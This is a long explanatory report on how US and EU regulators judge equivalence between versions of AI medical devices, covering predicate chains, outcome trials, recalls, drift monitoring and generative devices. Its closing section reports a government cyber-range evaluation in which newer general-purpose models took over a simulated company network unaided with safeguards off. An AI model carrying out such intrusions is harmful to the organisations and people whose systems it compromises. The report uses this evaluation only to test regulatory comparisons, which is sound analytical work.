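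Published results don't yet show how companies choose the references they compare updates against. Fibresolve's comparison can't show which kind the company chose, because at a first update the original version is also the latest. Therapixel's fixed pass mark works like Baseline, except that it doesn't depend on how good the original was.

Ordinary 510(k) clearance can work more like Reset, because a company may cite its own latest cleared version as the predicate. This can happen even with a PCCP. Suppose a plan allows sensitivity to fall 2 points below the original, and the company later files a new 510(k) for the updated program. If the FDA clears it, the company can start a new plan with that version as the reference. Three such plans in a row could lower sensitivity from 92 to 86 percent, though none allowed a loss of more than 2 points. A new filing would be a natural time for the thorough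 review that Feng, Emerson and Simon suggested, but the FDA doesn't plan to reopen the old updates.

So far there is little real-world experience to compare with the simulations. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that fewer than 2 percent of FDA-authorised AI devices were reported to have been retrained on new data.

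## What evidence stands behind cleared AI devices, and whether failures are caught later

Testing a retrained model against its previous version can show that the new one is no worse, but not whether the previous one helped patients. Finding that out requires studying patient outcomes, and for most AI-enabled devices there is no public evidence that anyone has done so.

### Three devices out of 1,357

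In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov for trials of every AI-enabled device that the FDA had authorised up to 5 December 2025. They linked only 34 devices, or 2.5 percent, to a registered trial. Of these, 12 had posted results in the registry, and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication.

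Only three devices had a trial whose main measure was patients' health, which included outcomes such as death, stroke, hospital readmission, quality of life and the ability to work. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main measure was accuracy or a similar stand-in, which the researchers did not count as a health outcome. Most trials were small, and nine enrolled fewer than 100 people. Radiology had three trials for 1,059 devices, while heart medicine had 12 trials for 126 devices.

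The method could easily miss trials. The researchers used software to collect registration numbers from the FDA's public summaries, so a trial counted only if the company had cited its number there. Trials that began after clearance or were run by independent researchers would usually be missing, and some summaries were inaccessible. The researchers also ran an automated search of published papers, but all the main figures start from the 34 registered trials, so "at least three" is a safer reading than "three". The count of 34 may also be slightly too high, since the article's own table lists four of these "prospective" trials as retrospective.

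Medical Xpress (2024) reports on a study that found more evidence. Of the 521 devices studied, 148 had prospective validation, meaning that researchers tested them on patients as they came in, and 22 had a randomised trial. But 226 had no published clinical validation.

The FDA's summaries suggest that the usual evidence for an AI device is a test on stored data. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) covers the public files of 903 devices. The files report a clinical performance study for 505 devices, report that none was done for 218, and don't give this information for the other 180. Of the 505 studies, 193 were retrospective, 41 were prospective but not randomised, and 12 were randomised. The files don't give the design of the other 259.

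Modified devices may have even less evidence supporting them. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found no reported clinical testing for 12 of 61 orthopaedic AI devices cleared through an ordinary 510(k), and for 4 of 7 cleared through the quicker Special 510(k), which is for changes to a manufacturer's own device.

*FDA-Cleared AI Faces an Evidence Gap* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) points out that none of this shows the devices are unsafe or useless. Abulibdeh and colleagues had no comparison group of ordinary devices, so their figures can't show whether AI devices are worse in this respect. There was also little clinical evidence for disc lasers.

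### When accuracy is enough

A diagnostic program doesn't treat anyone, so it improves a patient's health only if a doctor acts on its answer and the treatment works. If doctors already know that those later steps go well, it is fair to judge the program by its accuracy rather than by whether it reduces deaths. A program that helps a radiologist find more broken wrists, of the kind that doctors already know how to treat, almost certainly helps patients.

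The argument is weaker when the program finds different cases from the ones doctors found before. Suppose a more sensitive program detects very small cancers. The evidence that treatment helps comes mostly from larger cancers, and some small ones would never have caused trouble. The program could become more accurate while more patients had surgery they didn't need.

Even when a program is accurate by itself, doctors may also ignore its alerts or trust it too much. The older mammogram software, for example, didn't make radiologists any more accurate. Checking for this problem requires a test of doctors using the software, but not necessarily a trial that follows patients for years.

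The benefit of predictive devices is even harder to show. An alert that a patient is likely to develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, helps only if staff can do something useful that they weren't already doing. Similarly, a disc laser could achieve its technical result without helping the patient.

Poor accuracy, on the other hand, can be enough to reject a program without a trial. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a study of the Epic Sepsis Model, which more than half of US hospitals had installed. The model missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalized patients. They present this as a failure of FDA-cleared AI, although the model does not seem to have been cleared. The study is a better argument for testing software in the hospitals that use it than for or against the 510(k) route.

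### A trial with 106,000 women

Outcome trials are difficult in breast screening because few women have cancer and a missed cancer can take two years to appear. Swedish researchers have completed one, called MASAI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms.

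In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is normal in Sweden. In the other group, a program called Transpara first gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The program also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists.

The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening round. The researchers wanted to show that AI support did not raise this rate by more than 20 percent.

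| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12 percent lower with AI, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. AI support therefore met the trial's test for being no worse, but the trial did not show that it was better. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI support also reduced screen reading by 44 percent.

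The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it needs interpreting. Screening with AI found roughly 75 more cancers than screening without it, yet only 11 fewer cancers appeared between rounds (82 against 93), so most of the extra cancers would not have surfaced within two years. Radiologists might have found them at the next round, in which case finding them early could still help, or they might never have harmed the woman. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, takes the hopeful view, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. A trial would need many more years to show whether fewer women die.

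A search of FDA summaries can miss a trial like MASAI. Abulibdeh and colleagues would have found MASAI only if a company had cited the trial's registration number in a summary. A Swedish cancer charity, regional cancer centres and the government funded it, much as a public insurance body, not a laser company, paid for the Dutch disc trial.

### The version that the trial tested

The first women joined MASAI in April 2021, and the final results came out in January 2026. The trial used version 1.7 of Transpara. The FDA cleared version 1.7.0 in June 2021 and version 1.7.2 in August 2022, while women were still joining the trial. It cleared version 2.1.0 in November 2024, 14 months before the final results.

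That is a fairly normal pace for this product. *Screenpoint Medical B.V*, an unofficial list of clearances, shows six for Transpara between November 2018 and November 2024, or about one every 14 months. The trial therefore lasted about four update cycles, and a company that retrained every quarter would have produced 19 versions in that time.

Whether the result still applies depends on how much the program changed. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 on 117,709 Norwegian screening exams from 2009 to 2018. They already knew which women had cancer:

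| Exams given the top score of 10 | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that radiologists found at screening (737) | 642 | 689 |
| Interval cancers (200) | 90 | 89 |
| False alarms by radiologists (3,071) | 774 | 963 |

The new version was clearly better at picking out the cancers that radiologists had found. It was no better on interval cancers, the main measure in MASAI. Although the number of interval cancers with the top score fell by only one, 23 gained that score and 24 lost it. The new version also gave the top score to more of the women whom radiologists had called back unnecessarily, so it might lead to more false alarms.

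Version 2.1 would probably do about as well as 1.7 in a trial like MASAI, but that is an inference from accuracy, and the Norwegian mammograms all came from one manufacturer's machines.

The FDA cleared version 2.1.0 as an aid for a doctor who is reading a mammogram, with version 1.7.2 as the predicate. The company's main test ran the program by itself on 10,207 stored exams, 1,350 of them with cancer. The very large MASAI trial used the program's score to decide whether one radiologist or two should read an exam, a use the US label does not cover.

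### A trial for each version, product or use

Requiring a new trial for each version would give the most direct evidence, but in breast screening the results would always be for software that hospitals had stopped using. New trials could work where outcomes come quickly. A trial of stroke software, for example, could measure how many patients are disabled after three months. Researchers can also publish partial results early. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that MASAI's interim safety analysis covered the first 80,033 women and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. That was enough to show that detection had not fallen, but not to assess interval cancers.

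Another possibility is one trial for each product, followed by accuracy tests for its updates. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose a version of this in three stages: tests on varied stored data before clearance, a prospective study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and afterwards a trial that measures the health of at least 2,000 patients. The stages are sensible, but the number of patients needed depends on the product. At the Swedish rate, 2,000 women would have only three or four interval cancers, far too few to compare two groups. A trial of 2,000 stroke patients, about half of whom would normally end up disabled, could detect a difference of roughly 6 percentage points in the disability rate.

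A company that already has clearance has little reason to hurry such a trial. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, suggest making clearances expire unless the company supplies confirming data. Such a rule would have given the makers of disc lasers a strong reason to run a trial in the 1990s. But it would be hard on small companies, and dozens of them might have to repeat nearly the same trial for very similar programs.

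The cheapest option is a trial for each type of use. MASAI would then count as evidence for using AI scores to decide how many radiologists read a mammogram, whichever program produced the scores. A rival would have to show that its program was at least as accurate as Transpara on the same exams. This would again mean comparison with a predicate, but the chain would begin with a program that had passed a trial on patients, and each rival would compare its program with that one instead of the most recently cleared one.

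The weakness is that two programs with the same accuracy can miss different cancers, and radiologists may respond to them differently. Companies also have less reason to pay for the first trial when every competitor can use the result, a problem that public funding solved in Sweden.

For most diagnostic software, the best trade-off seems to be a trial for each type of use, with side-by-side accuracy tests for new products and versions. The case for relying on another product's trial is much weaker when software acts without a doctor's check or looks for disease that no tested program has looked for.

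### What the recalls were for

Once a device is on sale, a recall is the most visible sign that something has gone wrong. It doesn't always take the product off the market, because a company can often correct the fault where the device is, for instance with a software patch. Three teams have counted recalls of AI-enabled devices, and *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* offers a comparison with ordinary 510(k) devices:

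| Source | Devices | Recalled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windecker and colleagues | 903 with AI | 43 | 4.8% |
| Lee and colleagues | 950 with AI | 60 | 6.3% |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 with AI | 40 | 5.8% |
| *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* | 3,194 for plastic surgery | 197 | 6.2% |

AI-enabled devices don't stand out in how often they are recalled, although many are new and have had less time to fail. Their recalls tend to come early. The median time from authorisation to recall was 1.2 years in the study by Windecker and colleagues. Lee and colleagues found that 43 percent of recalls came within 12 months of clearance, about twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

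Part of that difference must come from the devices' age, since a product cleared last year can't yet have had a recall in its fifth year. But Lee and colleagues also estimated recall rates that allow for this, and the first year still seems to be the riskiest. About 3.4 percent of devices had a recall in their first year, and then about 1.6 percent a year for the next two.

Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found 113 recalls across 40 devices, and 85 of the recalls involved software. Some faults were serious: one system could flip images left to right, another could bring up a different patient's scan, and others calculated the wrong dose of radiation. Other faults were purely mechanical, such as a cracked probe handle, grease that left marks on head scans, and a scanner loud enough to damage hearing.

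Very few of these recalls involved a model giving wrong answers. Lin and colleagues give an example for each of the 40 devices, and only one, "low sensitivity", clearly describes software that missed too much disease. A few others, such as "incorrect measurements", might. Lee and colleagues put 109 of their 182 recalls under "diagnostic or measurement errors", but that category would presumably also include a flipped image.

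Among the 903 devices, companies recalled 12.1 percent of those that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1 percent of those that were software alone. The low rate for software could mean that it works well, or that its failures go unnoticed, because it is harder to notice that a model has become slightly worse than that a scanner won't start.

### Whether better evidence prevents recalls

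Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). They adjusted for the type of company, the medical specialty and the period of clearance, but not for whether the device included hardware. Hardware could explain some of the association, because a new scanner may be cleared without a clinical study and has many parts that can break. If the lack of testing did cause the recalls, the finding would be a strong argument for asking for more evidence before clearance.

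Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues but allowed for hardware, and found a much weaker link between clinical studies and recalls. They estimated that a typical radiology device had a 3.7 percent chance of a recall in its first year if it had a clinical study and 4.9 percent if it didn't, with wide, overlapping ranges. Their statistical method pulls weak effects towards zero, so the true difference may be larger, but with only 43 recalls it is hard to be confident either way.

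Ren and colleagues also found that recalls were more common when people had reported problems with how a device was used. The estimated risk of recall was about three times as high, though the range of plausible values just included no effect. A clinical study at a few well-run hospitals might not reveal such problems, so this finding supports monitoring devices after release as much as testing them before.

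### Devices descended from recalled ones

A recalled device can still serve as a predicate. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), a study in *JAMA*, examined 510(k) devices of all kinds that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Class I is the lowest risk class for devices but the most serious level of recall, where serious harm or death is likely. The study identified predicates for 127 of these devices, and 56 of the 127 had cited a predicate that also had a Class I recall.

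Devices that relied on a predicate with a Class I recall were 6.4 times as likely to have such a recall themselves as matched devices (confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4). A second study in the same journal measured a broader risk and found that devices citing predicates with three or more ongoing recalls were 81 percent more likely than average to be recalled, according to MedTech Dive.

These are large effects, but they don't show that faults passed from predicate to device because of the 510(k) route. A device and its predicate often come from the same company and do the same job. If the company has poor quality control, making it cite a different predicate would change nothing. If the two products share a faulty design, reviewers should be looking at the predicate. A critic interviewed by RAPS (2023), a society for regulatory specialists, added that a product that was sound when the FDA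 reviewed it can be recalled because of unforeseen events or a later change to the product. Still, a recalled predicate seems a good reason for reviewers to ask what the company has done differently.

Devices that go through premarket approval, the stricter route, are recalled more often than devices cleared through 510(k). *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* followed devices of all kinds and estimated that 32.0 percent of those with premarket approval would have a recall within nine years, compared with 12.6 percent of those with 510(k) clearance. Devices that need approval are riskier and often more complicated, so the difference is not an argument for less review, and recall counts can't show how well the 510(k) route works.

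*Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* gives some reason to doubt that frequent updates are harmless by default. It found that each additional supplement per year for changes to an approved device was associated with a 28 percent higher risk of recall. However, few of these changes probably resembled retraining a model, and companies may more often modify products that already have problems.

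### Finding failures after release

Adverse-event reports pick up few faults in AI devices. Lin and colleagues found 489 reports, which covered only 36 of the 691 devices they studied. Most concerned malfunctions, 30 concerned injuries and one concerned a death. Of the 40 recalled devices, 26 had no reports. Ren and colleagues also searched safety notices from 18 European countries and still found nothing for 22 of the 43 recalled devices in their study. Companies evidently learn of many faults in other ways, presumably through their own tests and customers' complaints, which outsiders mostly cannot see.

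A model can also become less accurate without any fault in the software, because its patients or scanners have changed. This is called performance drift. Hospitals or companies can watch for it by tracking the model's inputs, such as patients' ages and the make of scanner, and its outputs, such as the share of scans it flags. This takes little effort because nobody has to know the correct diagnosis.

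Suppose a program checks 1,000 chest X-rays a week for collapsed lungs. Ten patients have one, and the program flags 80 X-rays, including nine of those ten. If a new X-ray machine causes the program to flag 120, anyone watching the count will notice within a week. But if the program starts to miss two of the ten collapsed lungs each week instead of one, it will flag 79 X-rays, and chance alone commonly moves the weekly count by about 9 in either direction. Someone watching only the total would need about nine years of data to notice the drop reliably, even if nothing else changed.

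To find missed disease, someone has to compare the program's answers with what doctors later learned about the patients. A single hospital may have too few patients for this. A small one that screens 2,000 women a year might see ten with cancer, so it would need 30 years to collect the about 300 cases needed to notice a fall in sensitivity from 90 to 85 percent. The comparison has to draw on many hospitals, either through the company or through a registry like the one Larsen and colleagues used to compare two versions of Transpara.

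RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* reports the agency's view that companies mostly assess these devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, which do not predict well how the devices will behave as conditions change. In a discussion paper open for comments until 1 December 2025, the FDA asked how to measure performance in everyday use but did not require anyone to monitor it. Its questions included which measures people use, where the data come from, what should trigger a closer look, and how doctors' use of a device affects its results.

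The American Hospital Association replied that the FDA's reporting system needs to capture problems specific to AI, such as a mismatch between the training data and a hospital's patients. But it does not want hospitals to do most of the work. According to 24x7, a trade magazine about medical equipment, the association warned that small, rural and safety-net hospitals may lack the staff and technical resources to manage complex AI. It asked the FDA to focus on higher-risk devices and suggested that manufacturers submit detailed monitoring plans in return for a simpler clearance process.

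Harrison.ai's petition proposed a similar exchange, which the FDA rejected partly because it had no way to evaluate each company's monitoring plan. Reviewing the plan along with the device would mostly resolve that objection. The company would still need hospitals to send it their patients' eventual diagnoses, and the hospitals least able to do so may be the ones whose patients differ most from the training data.

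## Whether equivalence can be judged for generative and general-purpose AI

A stroke program either flags a blocked artery or doesn't, so a company can easily compare two versions. Versions of generative AI, which produces new text, images or sound, are much harder to compare because a patient can ask a chatbot anything, and the chatbot can answer the same question in many ways. Many generative products are built on general-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that can do many tasks and have no single stated use.

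The equivalence test begins with intended use, so it is not obvious how to apply it to a general-purpose model. A company could label its chatbot like a scalpel, naming only what the tool does, for instance "answers questions about health". But that label would cover both explaining a leaflet and telling someone with chest pain to stay at home. In the second case, the chatbot is closer to a treatment than a tool under the FDA's old criterion for lasers. If the developer claims no medical purpose, the FDA generally doesn't review the chatbot. But MedTech Dive reports that nearly a quarter of people in one study of language-model users had turned to a model for mental health.

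### Why the FDA doubts that a sample is enough

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The agency stresses on its web page for the paper that the document is not guidance and doesn't change policy.

The FDA has traditionally expected companies to test software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the agency now thinks the range for generative devices "may be too large for such testing to be practical". Even a chatbot that asks ten questions with four fixed answers each allows about a million different conversations, and free text allows far more.

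A company can estimate how often an AI gives dangerous answers without testing every possible conversation, so the number of possible conversations is not really the obstacle. If it tests 3,000 conversations chosen at random and finds no dangerous answers, it can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations would contain one, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. This holds for a million possible conversations or a trillion, just as a pollster doesn't need a bigger sample for a bigger country.

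The company can't easily take a random sample of conversations that haven't happened yet. Hospitals have archives of old X-rays, but nobody has an archive of what patients will ask a new product, and patients may ask different things once they trust it. Ruling out rare failures is also expensive. To show that dangerous answers occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations, the company would need about 300,000 conversations, and someone qualified would have to check each one.

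Checking the output is difficult because two good doctors may answer the same question differently. The output can also contain errors unrelated to the task. Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate, gives the example of a tool that summarises a consultation and adds a diagnosis nobody discussed.

### An exam for software

No one can test a generative AI device on every possible input, just as medical schools can't test a doctor on every possible patient. The FDA is therefore considering a "competency-based" approach, loosely modelled on how doctors qualify. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes it in detail.

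The amount of testing would depend on how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy is low-risk, but advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high-risk, even though the software only provides information. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make that advice less directive. For software that acts by itself, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection would rank as less risky than ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke.

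The company would first run the finished product through large sets of test cases, which the FDA calls benchmarking. The agency lists ten abilities to test, including recognising emergencies, staying within the product's scope, calculating doses, and giving consistent answers when a question is reworded. Sending every patient to the emergency department would also count as a failure.

The company would then check how the product performs with patients, using one or more of these methods:

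- running it on past patients' records
- running it alongside normal care, with its answers hidden from staff ("shadow deployment")
- having trained actors play patients
- having clinicians judge its work on real cases
- a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial

Shadow deployment partly solves the sampling problem, because the inputs come from real use. It works less well for a chatbot that talks to patients, because they can't converse naturally with software whose replies are hidden.

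The FDA suggests judging open-ended answers against the consensus of a panel of clinicians, or against "a median clinician in practice". Either would be a big change from comparing a device with its predicate. A clinician's standard of care doesn't fall when a company releases a slightly worse product, so using it as the benchmark would limit predicate creep much as Therapixel's fixed pass mark does.

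However, exams may be less informative about software than about people. An examiner can assume that a doctor who treats a difficult heart case correctly also knows many simpler things the exam didn't test. A model's abilities can be much more uneven, so it might match the median doctor on average while making a few mistakes that almost no doctor would make. Public test questions may also have been in the model's training data, a problem the FDA acknowledges.

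In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) thinks that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for checks that device makers already do. She thinks a more basic question is missing: how should a company specify what a generative device is supposed to do, so that there is something to test it against?

### Where a predicate would fit

The FDA doesn't explain how competency testing would work with the existing routes. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm alert, says it is unclear how the agency's risk grid relates to Classes I, II and III. The FDA also leaves open whether it would need new powers. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress has ordered the agency to identify any new powers it needs to monitor AI devices after release. It also reports that some people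 would rather regulate generative AI like a health care provider than a device.

Part of the plan could probably work under current law. The first generative device of a given type could go through De Novo, and the FDA could make competency tests a special control for that type. Later products would still need a predicate and would also have to pass the tests. The stricter categories of radiology software already work this way. But the device type must be narrow enough to write controls for, such as a chatbot for adjusting asthma treatment, and a general medical adviser may be too broad.

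### What the comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the risk grid as a guide to how much evidence a company needs, but not as a way to decide a device's class, its route to market or whether it has a predicate. The Chamber worries about sharp boundaries on the grid, where a small difference in how a company describes its product would lead to a much heavier burden. It also objects to treating software as riskier just because patients use it.

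The Chamber would replace tests of general "competency" with tests of specific tasks, such as gathering information, assessing the patient, identifying treatments, recognising when to escalate, and responding to new information. Those tasks cover most of a doctor's job and overlap heavily with the FDA's ten abilities, so the two sides may disagree less than they seem. But the wording matters, because calling a program "competent" instead of listing the tasks it passed suggests that it can also handle tasks nobody tested.

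Provider groups want the companies that make these devices to be responsible for their safety and performance because those companies are best equipped to evaluate them, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026).

The most consequential proposal is probably the FDA's suggestion that it might accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a study before sale tests only one version at one moment and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells engineering and regulatory services to such companies. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered a similar exchange for other devices but, in her experience, has been reluctant to go through with it.

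There is a case for the exchange if the device's failures are visible and the company can fix them quickly, but the case is weaker for a chatbot that gives medical advice. If a patient stays at home on its advice and has a heart attack, the heart attack may never be linked to the conversation. As with diagnostic software, monitoring can find that failure only if someone follows up with patients.

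### A cleared device with a language model inside

In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative device. In September a spokesperson for the health department told MedTech Dive that this was still true. The FDA has given several generative products "breakthrough" status, which gives their makers closer contact with reviewers but not permission to sell. These products include tools from Aidoc and a subsidiary of Radiology Partners for interpreting chest X-rays and drafting reports.

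The company UpDoc announced on 25 June 2026 that the FDA had cleared its diabetes app, which it describes as the first cleared medical software with patient-facing language models. The FDA cleared the app on 23 December 2025. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes software that gives adults with type 2 diabetes instructions for taking insulin, based on a plan set by their health care provider.

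Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains how both statements can be defended. In the app, the patient talks with a language model, but a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. The FDA put the app in the same product category as drug dose calculators. Whether the app counts as a generative device therefore depends on whether the term means a device that contains generative AI or one whose medical decision comes from it.

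The design makes equivalence much easier to judge. For any plan and set of blood sugar readings, the algorithm gives one dose, which reviewers can compare with an older calculator's. The language model adds a smaller but less familiar risk. If a patient says "fifteen" and the model records "fifty", the algorithm will correctly calculate a dose from the wrong number. People also mistype numbers into ordinary calculators, so the FDA could reasonably treat this as an old question about wrong inputs. That would be harder to argue for a model that reassured a patient with dangerously low blood sugar.

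The review took 85 days, well under the 151-day median for AI clearances in 2024. The app's category is almost as odd as the one for disc lasers. According to Innolitics' copy of the clearance letter, the FDA classified the app under a regulation for calculators that predict lung function.

At least one generative product is reaching patients without a clearance. An FDA pilot called TEMPO exempts selected companies from review before sale while they collect data from real use. MedTech Dive reports that one participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice.

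### When the model underneath changes

Suppose a company sells an asthma chatbot but rents the model behind it from another developer. The company's software sends each patient's message to the model, along with instructions such as "tell anyone who is breathless at rest to call an ambulance". If the developer replaces the model with a newer version, the chatbot's behavior can change even though the company has changed nothing. For example, the new model might be better at most things but slightly more reassuring, so that it sometimes asks another question before mentioning the ambulance.

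The ordinary rule on modifications assumes that the manufacturer decides what to change. When a device is built on another company's model, that company decides, perhaps without knowing that the device exists. The FDA holds that the device manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, whoever built the model. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering a range of controls for such changes, from internal record-keeping to prior FDA authorisation.

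The company's simplest protection is a contract that keeps it on one version of the model until it has tested the next. This only delays the problem, because developers usually retire old versions eventually, and the company may then have to change versions on the developer's schedule.

The company can also test the device every night, as Innolitics suggests, to catch unannounced changes. If 500 test conversations normally contain about 10 minor errors and one night's set contains 20, something has probably changed. Changes in the rate of dangerous errors are much harder to detect. If these errors normally occur in 1 of 5,000 conversations and the rate doubles, the company would need about 80 nights of new conversations to have an 80 percent chance of noticing. A set of test cases focused on emergencies would do better, but only for the emergencies that someone thought to include.

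A PCCP seems like the natural tool for approved switches, and the FDA suggests it. But the agency's existing guidance calls for a limited number of specific changes, and the device company can't describe what another developer will do to its model next year, only the tests that the new version must pass. Instead of a specific change, such as retraining on scans from a new machine, the plan would have to cover any replacement that passes, and the FDA would have to trust the tests completely.

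The agency has also suggested a voluntary master file, in which a model developer would confidentially give the FDA information about its model, including its training data, known failures in health care and commitments to announce updates. A device company could then refer to the file with the developer's permission. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, compares this to a capsule maker that tells the FDA its recipe without revealing it to the drug company that uses the capsules. However, a capsule maker depends on selling to drug companies, whereas medical devices are a tiny market for the largest AI developers. The FDA itself mentions their "limited incentive to disclose".

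This also complicates the provider groups' argument. Neither the device company nor the model's developer is well equipped to evaluate the product alone, because the device company knows the patients and the task, while the developer knows how the model was trained and what is in the next update.

### The EU's "safe reference model"

European rules for general-purpose models contain something close to a predicate. The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable models, and the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter covers four main risks, which are loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers can do less work on a risk if their model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model".

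The reference model must either have passed the chapter's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the chapter was published. The developer must also know the reference model well enough, which the code assumes if the developer built it, and must have no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

To qualify as similarly safe, the new model must not create materially different ways for the harm to happen. It must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks. It must also have no known difference in design, abilities or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk.

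| | US predicate | EU safe reference model |
|---|---|---|
| What must match | Intended use | The ways in which harm could happen |
| Performance | At least as safe and effective | No more capable on relevant tests |
| Benefit of a match | Permission to sell | Less outside evaluation and reporting |
| If the older product proves unsafe | The newer one generally keeps its clearance | The developer has six months to find another reference or do the work it skipped |

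The benefit is fairly modest. The developer can skip outside testing of the model for that risk before release, and doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access for research afterwards. If the model is similarly safe for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report. It must still do its own assessment of the model and explain to the EU's AI Office why the comparison is justified.

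The code also deals with creep better than the 510(k) route does. On a natural reading, a model that skipped outside evaluation can't become a reference for the next one, because it hasn't gone through the full process. Every comparison would be with a model that had a full assessment or one from before July 2025.

That exception for older models resembles the treatment of devices that were on sale before May 1976, but it is less worrying. A pre-1976 device can support the clearance of something far more powerful, whereas a new model that cites a model from early 2025 has to be about as weak as that older model, so few developers of leading models could use the exception.

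### Planned changes under the AI Act

For AI systems with specific high-risk uses, including many medical devices, the AI Act has a rule more like the FDA's rule on modifications. A company must repeat its conformity assessment, the European check before sale, after a "substantial modification". This is a change the company did not plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes the company set out in advance in its technical documents don't count as substantial modifications.

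Under a US plan, an updated system must remain substantially equivalent to the predicate, whereas a European company has to show that the updated system still meets the Act's requirements, regardless of how it compares with earlier systems. The European approach avoids chains of comparison, but its requirements are general, such as an "appropriate level of accuracy", so someone still has to decide what level is sufficient. An updated system could also perform worse than the previous version and still comply.

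The EU AI Act is stricter about outside models than the FDA's proposal. Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to give technical information to companies that build on them and keep it up to date. Developers of models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. A company that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one takes on all of a provider's duties for that system.

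In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. So the European rule on planned changes has no track record yet, while the FDA has been clearing plans for such changes for several years.

### Three models from one developer

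General-purpose models now change enough between versions to seriously challenge the idea of equivalence. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, the UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated company network without help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

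OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so the results don't show that either model could do the same to a well-defended company. They still show a large change in ability, unless Sol was tested without the extra access.

Whether an equivalence test would have caught the change depends on what it compares:

| Test | Sol to GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra |
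|---|---|---|
| Same intended use? | Passes | Passes |
| At least as good at its tasks? | Passes, presumably | Passes, presumably |
| No better at breaking into this network? | Fails | Passes |
| Unable to break into this network at all? | Fails | Fails |

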